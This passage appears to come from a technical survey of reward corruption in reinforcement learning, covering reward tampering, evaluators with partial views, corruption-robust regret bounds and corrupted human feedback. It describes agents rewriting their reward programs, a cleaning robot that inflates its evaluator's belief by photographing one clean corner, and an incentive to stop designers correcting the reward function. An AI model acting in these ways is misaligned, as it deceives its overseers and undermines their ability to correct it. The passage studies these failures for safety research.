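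One way to discourage an agent from rewriting its reward program is to have it judge all future events by its present reward function. Suppose the robot plans 100 steps ahead and receives a reward of 0.8 per step for cleaning, a total of 80. It could instead spend one step rewriting the program so that every later step gives a reward of 1. An ordinary agent would do so because it would expect a total of 99. An agent that judged the later steps by the present program would expect 0 from 99 steps without cleaning, so it would keep cleaning. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the future program to the quantity the agent maximises.

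Designers can guard against false inputs by basing the reward on the robot's belief about the kitchen instead of on the image. A well-informed robot then gains nothing by putting a picture in front of the camera, because the picture does not change what it believes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that combining such principles can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

This analysis concerns incentives, so it does not address regret or provide any guarantee about learning. An agent with no reason to tamper may still break its camera by accident, or enter a room where someone else has broken it. Basing reward on beliefs is open to the same objection as Hibbard's proposal, since a robot that believes a dirty kitchen is clean will be satisfied with it. Judging the future by the present reward function also gives the agent a reason to stop designers from correcting a mistake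 in that function, unless they make the agent ignore the possibility of such changes.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Many language models are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the models' outputs. These people are part of the reward channel, and their view may be incomplete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when training assumes that evaluators see everything but they see only part of it.

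In their model, an evaluator sees some observations of what the agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected total reward under that belief. Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent reward. The table gives an invented example in which a robot cleans a floor and sends photographs to its owner. The owner has found that when a photograph of one corner looks good, the floor is clean nine times out of ten.

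| Situation and behaviour | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning worked, one corner photographed | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cleaning worked, every tile photographed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cleaning failed, one clean corner photographed | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cleaning failed, floor cleaned again and every tile photographed | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The robot learns to photograph the one clean corner after a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its performance. After a success, the robot learns to waste time photographing every tile, which they call overjustification because the policy gives up true reward to correct an underestimate. If cleaning works half the time, the trained robot earns an average true reward of 0.475 but appears to earn 0.925. The best policy earns 0.85 but appears to earn only 0.8.

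Whenever the policy with the highest apparent reward is not truly optimal, it provably has at least one of these two faults compared with an optimal policy. Policies are therefore judged by true reward, and the regret in the example is 0.375 per floor.

The owner's belief can change. If they inspected a few floors in person, they would notice that pictures of a single corner now come only from dirty floors, and the trick would stop working. Designers can also account for the evaluator's limited view when they interpret the feedback. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes lets them recover the true reward, but that in other cases different reward functions would produce exactly the same feedback, so more feedback would not help.

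### Perturbed perception, interruption and safe exploration

A person who can stop the agent offers some protection when its perception fails. Research on safe interruptibility aims to keep agents from learning to avoid or seek such interruptions, but earlier work assumed that the agent perceives its environment correctly. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Aslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) add an adversary who perturbs the agent's perception. They propose that agents should combine resilience to such perturbations with safe interruptibility and safe exploration in the limit, meaning that exploration stays safe as learning continues indefinitely.

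They find a trade-off between the probability that the agent eventually follows the optimal policy and the probability that it escapes a dangerous situation the adversary has created. Suppose the cleaning robot stands in the shower but sees the kitchen, where its policy is to stay. If it always follows this policy, it never leaves. If it moves to another room with probability 0.01 at each step, it gets out after 100 steps on average, but it also wastes about one step in a hundred when its senses work. Earlier work on interruptible agents required the agent to follow the optimal policy with certainty in the limit, which left it no chance of escape.

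Aslund and colleagues show that an agent can be both interruptible and resilient to the adversary. They judge the agent by its behaviour in the limit, not by its regret along the way, and it can escape without learning that its senses are wrong. But the randomness that lets it escape is dangerous near a trap. If a robot works beside an open stairwell for 1,000 steps and has a 1% chance of moving towards it at each step, its chance of not falling is less than 1 in 20,000.

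## Corruption limited by a total budget

The shower sensor is wrong on every visit, but many faults are temporary. An attacker may have access to a system for one night, or a server may log zeros until someone restarts it. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies how well an agent can learn over many episodes if an adversary interferes with some of them. Its examples include click fraud in online advertising and clinical trial patients who ignore their prescriptions.

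Their theorems bound regret in terms of a corruption budget C, the total corruption over the whole run. This corruption can affect any state. In a CRMDP with at most q corrupt states, by contrast, corruption is confined to those states but may last forever.

### The model and its measures of corruption

The agent acts for T episodes of H steps and returns to the start after each episode. Most episodes share a single MDP, the uncorrupted environment. Before any episode, the adversary can replace that episode's rewards and transitions. The adversary knows the history and the agent's policy for that episode, but not the outcomes of the policy's random choices. The agent sees only the states it visits and the rewards it receives, so it does not know which episodes are corrupt.

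Let V(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in one uncorrupted episode, and V* the highest value any policy can reach. If the agent follows policy πₜ in episode t, its regret is

Σ [V* − V(πₜ)],

where the sum runs over all T episodes. If the adversary changes only the reward signal, this is regret in true reward. If it also changes where actions lead, the agent may lose up to H more in each corrupt episode. Lykouris and colleagues allow for this by adding CH to the regret.

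Researchers measure C in several ways:

- Lykouris and colleagues count the corrupt episodes.
- Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add up the size of the changes. At each step, they take the largest change in any state and action, with separate totals Cʳ for rewards and Cᵖ for transition probabilities.
- Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also add up sizes, but for some problems they use √(T Σ cₜ²) instead of Σ cₜ, where cₜ is the corruption in episode t.

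Suppose a kitchen sensor shows 0.79 instead of 0.8 in each of 10,000 one-step episodes. Counting the corrupted episodes gives C = 10,000, while adding up the sizes of the errors gives C = 100. The square-root measure is higher when corruption is concentrated in fewer episodes. Fifty episodes with an error of 1 give √(10,000 × 50), or about 707, but the same total error spread evenly over all 10,000 episodes gives only 50.

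### Why optimism fails

An optimistic agent stops trying an action once it looks bad enough, and an adversary can exploit this.

Suppose the robot chooses one room per episode. The kitchen has a true reward of 0.8 and the bedroom 0.5. After n visits to a room, the robot estimates the room's value as its average observed reward plus a commonly used bonus, √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of episodes so far. The adversary shows a reward of 0 whenever the robot enters the kitchen. Over 10,000 episodes, the robot enters the kitchen only about 60 times, because the bedroom's estimate is higher in all the others. A total corruption of about 50 causes almost 3,000 in regret.

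Action elimination is an alternative to optimism. The agent tries all its remaining actions equally often and drops an action once the upper end of its confidence interval falls below the lower end of another's. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that the standard form of this method fails too, because a little corruption can make the agent drop the best action. Wider intervals and more cautious sampling solve the problem when there is only one state.

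When episodes have many steps, however, trying actions equally often is too slow. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret of simple elimination can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, if only one sequence of 20 choices between two actions leads to a reward, an agent that chooses at random finds it about once in a million episodes.

### Combining optimism with elimination

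The SUPERVISED.C algorithm runs about log₂ T learners, called layers, on different amounts of data. Each episode goes to layer ℓ with a probability of at most about 2^(−ℓ). If 50 episodes are corrupt, layer 6 receives fewer than one of them on average (50/64), so slightly wider confidence intervals keep its estimates valid. Layer 1 learns faster because it receives most of the data, but it also receives most of the corrupt episodes, so its estimates are less reliable.

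Before each episode, the algorithm goes through the layers from the most robust to the least:

1. The layer calculates an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action in each state.
2. It removes any action whose upper bound is below the lower bound of another action. The removal lasts for this episode only.
3. It passes the remaining actions to the next layer, which may choose only among them.

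Each layer acts optimistically within its list. If corrupted data makes layer 1 estimate that the kitchen is worthless, layer 1 will choose the bedroom. Once layer 6 has enough uncorrupted data to establish that the kitchen is better, it removes the bedroom from the list, and layer 1 has to go to the kitchen.

A robust layer cannot correct a fragile layer's errors about states that the robust layer never visits. Each episode therefore starts under layer 1, and at every step, with a small probability, control passes to a more robust layer. The new layer continues from the current state, so it collects data on the states that the fragile layers visit. Layer ℓ also uses estimates from all episodes, with a margin that allows for up to 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.

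### From C√T + C² to √T + C

The worst-case regret of SUPERVISED.C is of order C√T + C², leaving out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps. For T = 10,000 episodes, of which C = 50 are corrupt, this is 7,500. If the reward in an episode is at most 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000, so the bound is informative only up to 61 corrupt episodes, or about 0.6 percent of the total.

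Chen, Du and Jamieson removed the product of C and √T. Their algorithm treats each complete policy as a single option and estimates how far it falls short of the best. A policy with an estimated shortfall of Δ gets about 1/Δ² trials in each phase of learning. The algorithm tries policies that look bad less often but never eliminates them, so it can later correct estimates distorted by early corruption.

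The first algorithm's bound is √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) if the adversary must act before seeing which policy the agent has drawn. With T = 10,000 and only rewards corrupted, by a total of 50, this gives 150. A second algorithm handles an adversary who can react to each action, and its bound is √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)², or 2,600 for the same total. The approach is impractical because there are too many policies. A flat with three rooms, three actions and ten steps has 3³⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁴.

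If designers know C, they can widen an algorithm's confidence intervals to match. Assuming too little corruption lets the adversary mislead the agent, while assuming too much slows learning. Wei and colleagues therefore run several copies of such an algorithm, each set for a value of C twice as high as the one before. In every episode they pick one copy at random, choosing those set for higher values less often. A copy that runs in few episodes is exposed to little of the corruption, so all the copies can use similar intervals.

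If a copy with a low guess receives much less reward per episode than one with a higher guess, its guess is probably below C. The algorithm then drops the lowest guess and starts again. The guesses begin near √T because a smaller C would not change the order of the bound. If the lowest guess were 128 and the true C were 1,000, the algorithm would drop at most three guesses. The resulting bound, √T + C, matches a known lower bound.

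| Algorithm | Measure of C | Worst-case regret, simplified | T = 10,000, C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Number of corrupt episodes | C√T + C² | 7,500 |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson, adversary sees each action | Total size of changes | √T + C² | 2,600 |
| Wei and colleagues | Total size of changes | √T + C | 150 |

The comparison is approximate because the definitions of C differ, and Lykouris and colleagues let T count steps instead of episodes.

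No algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the corruption budget C. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves this with an adversary who acts only when the agent picks the best of d actions, and makes that action look like the others. Each intervention uses 2 units of the budget. An agent with no other information picks the best action about once in d attempts, so the adversary can hide it for about dC/2 attempts.

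### When transitions are adversarial

*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a regret bound of √T + Cᵖ, which does not depend on how much the rewards change. The algorithm estimates how often it reaches each state, and corrupt transitions distort this estimate. Because it cannot tell which episodes are affected, it gives a state the largest correction that corruption could require, about as many times as the budget allows, and then stops. A further construction removes the need to know Cᵖ.

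Reward corruption does not appear in the bound because Jin and colleagues define regret differently, comparing the agent with the best fixed policy in the episodes after the adversary has altered them. This is the right standard if rewards really change, as when a shop's prices vary from day to day. If the adversary falsifies only the signal, an agent can have no regret by this standard and still lose true reward, like the robot that stands in the shower. When regret is measured against the uncorrupted environment, the bound is again √T + Cᵖ + Cʳ.

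Some limit on how much the transitions can change is necessary. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier result that if transitions can change arbitrarily, worst-case regret is at least of order min(T, √(2ᴴT)). With H = 20 steps per episode and T = 10,000 episodes, the second quantity is about 100,000, which exceeds T, so the regret can be proportional to T.

Work from 2026 refines these bounds. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) obtains a regret bound of U + √(UC), plus lower-order terms, where U is smaller when the best action is clearly better than the rest. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies problems with one state, where an action's reward is a linear function of its d features. The adversary sees each action before corrupting its reward.

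Standard algorithms for this setting divide an observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. If the agent takes an action 1 percent of the time, an error of 1 in its reward counts as 100. Di and Gu use an estimate that avoids this amplification and reduce the bound from √(d³T) + dC to d√T + dC. For d = 25 features and T = 10,000 rounds, the leading term falls from 12,500 to 2,500. The agent has to know the corruption budget C.

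### Permanent corruption exhausts any budget

The broken sensor in the shower adds 1 to C in every one-step episode, even if the robot never goes there, because C counts the largest error in any state. After 10,000 episodes, √T + C is 10,100, more than any agent could lose.

A better algorithm cannot solve this, because the robot gets the same readings whether the sensor works (C = 0) or is broken (C = 10,000). If an agent's regret is at most √T = 100 without corruption, it can spend at most 500 episodes outside the shower, since each of them earns at most 0.8 instead of 1. It behaves the same way when the sensor is broken, so it spends at least 9,500 episodes in the shower and loses at least 7,600. A strong guarantee for the uncorrupted case therefore makes the agent rely on the sensor even when it is permanently wrong.

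The algorithm of Wei and colleagues compares copies, but this does not detect the problem either. Every copy that settles in the shower observes a reward of 1, so none appears to do badly.

The table shows how C grows for different failures, if each affected episode has an error of 1.

| Failure | C after 10,000 episodes | C after 1 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on 50 episodes | 50 | 50 |
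| A server that logs false rewards for 200 episodes | 200 | 200 |
| Click fraud in 1 percent of episodes | 100 | 10,000 |
| The sensor in the shower | 10,000 | 1 million |
| A boat-race score that counts targets | 10,000 | 1 million |

A total budget fits the attack and the faulty log if someone eventually stops the attacker or repairs the server. It does not fit a flawed reward function like the one in CoastRunners, where the boat can collect the same undeserved points in the lagoon in every race, so the total corruption keeps growing.

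Click fraud at a steady rate is an intermediate case. C grows in proportion to T, but the simplified bound allows an average loss of only about 0.01 per episode in the long run. That bound omits factors that can be large. In the version for finite MDPs, Wei and colleagues multiply C by the number of states and the number of actions. The bound on the loss then becomes 0.09 per episode with three rooms and three actions, and 4 with 100 states and four actions, which is useless if an episode's reward is at most 1.

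Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, make the same criticism of corruption budgets. They point out that a large deviation in a single state makes the regret bound linear in the number of episodes. In their alternative model, transitions may change arbitrarily at Λ fixed steps in every episode but follow a stable pattern at all other steps. A network with one vulnerable router is an example.

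If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, the regret is at most of order H√(T(|S||A|)^(Λ+1)). With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a million episodes, this bound is 2 percent of the largest possible loss for one vulnerable step and 40 percent for three. If the agent does not know which steps are vulnerable, the regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The model covers permanently unreliable transitions but not permanently false rewards, because the rewards the agent receives are defined as the real ones.

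Budget guarantees also provide little assurance of safety. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) notes that this research bounds regret but does not address whether the agent satisfies constraints.

### Corrupted human preferences

Attackers or careless raters can also corrupt human comparisons of a language model's answers. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) claims the first proven guarantees for learning from a fixed set of comparisons when a fraction ε of them is corrupt. Its method finds the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, then chooses a policy that does well under the worst of them. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) combines protection against corruption with privacy for the raters. It also covers DPO, which trains a model on comparisons without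 first fitting a reward function.

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to several agents with different preferences. They measure how much the agents could gain by changing their policies individually. If the data cover all relevant behaviour, the part of this gain due to corruption is nearly proportional to ε. If the data cover only one equilibrium and each agent's departures from it, this part grows as √ε. For 1 percent corruption (ε = 0.01), the two values are about 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. More data reduces neither value, because the corruption budget is a fixed share of the data.

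*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that collects comparisons as it learns. A person compares each episode with a fixed reference, and an adversary who sees each answer can flip at most C answers in total. The agent tries to maximise its average reward in the worst fraction α of cases. A flipped answer does the most damage when the agent knows little about the kind of behaviour being compared, so the algorithm gives such comparisons less weight, and it sets each weight before it receives the answer.

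Over K episodes, the leading terms of the regret bound are

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of reward features and κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. An agent that cares only about the worst 5 percent of cases has a first term about 4.5 times as large as one that maximises average reward, but its corruption term is 20 times as large. An adversary can concentrate the errors on those few bad cases. In simulations with four kinds of attack, weighting consistently reduced regret compared with an unweighted version. The algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance.

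*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from M sources of preference labels, such as raters and automatic judges. Each source's probability of preferring one behaviour to another may differ from an ideal judge's, but these differences add up to at most ω per source over K episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of the paper's algorithm is at most √(K/M) + ω, and no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms.

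With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 50, the bound is 100. Using 100 sources reduces it only to 60, because the sources may all be wrong in the same way. An algorithm that treats the labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, which is 5,000 here.

Shi and colleagues motivate their model with systematic and persistent differences between sources, but a difference that stays the same size eventually exceeds any fixed ω. If every source deviates by five percentage points on each comparison, ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and 50,000 after a million. The bound on regret per episode then never falls below 0.05, however many sources the designers add.
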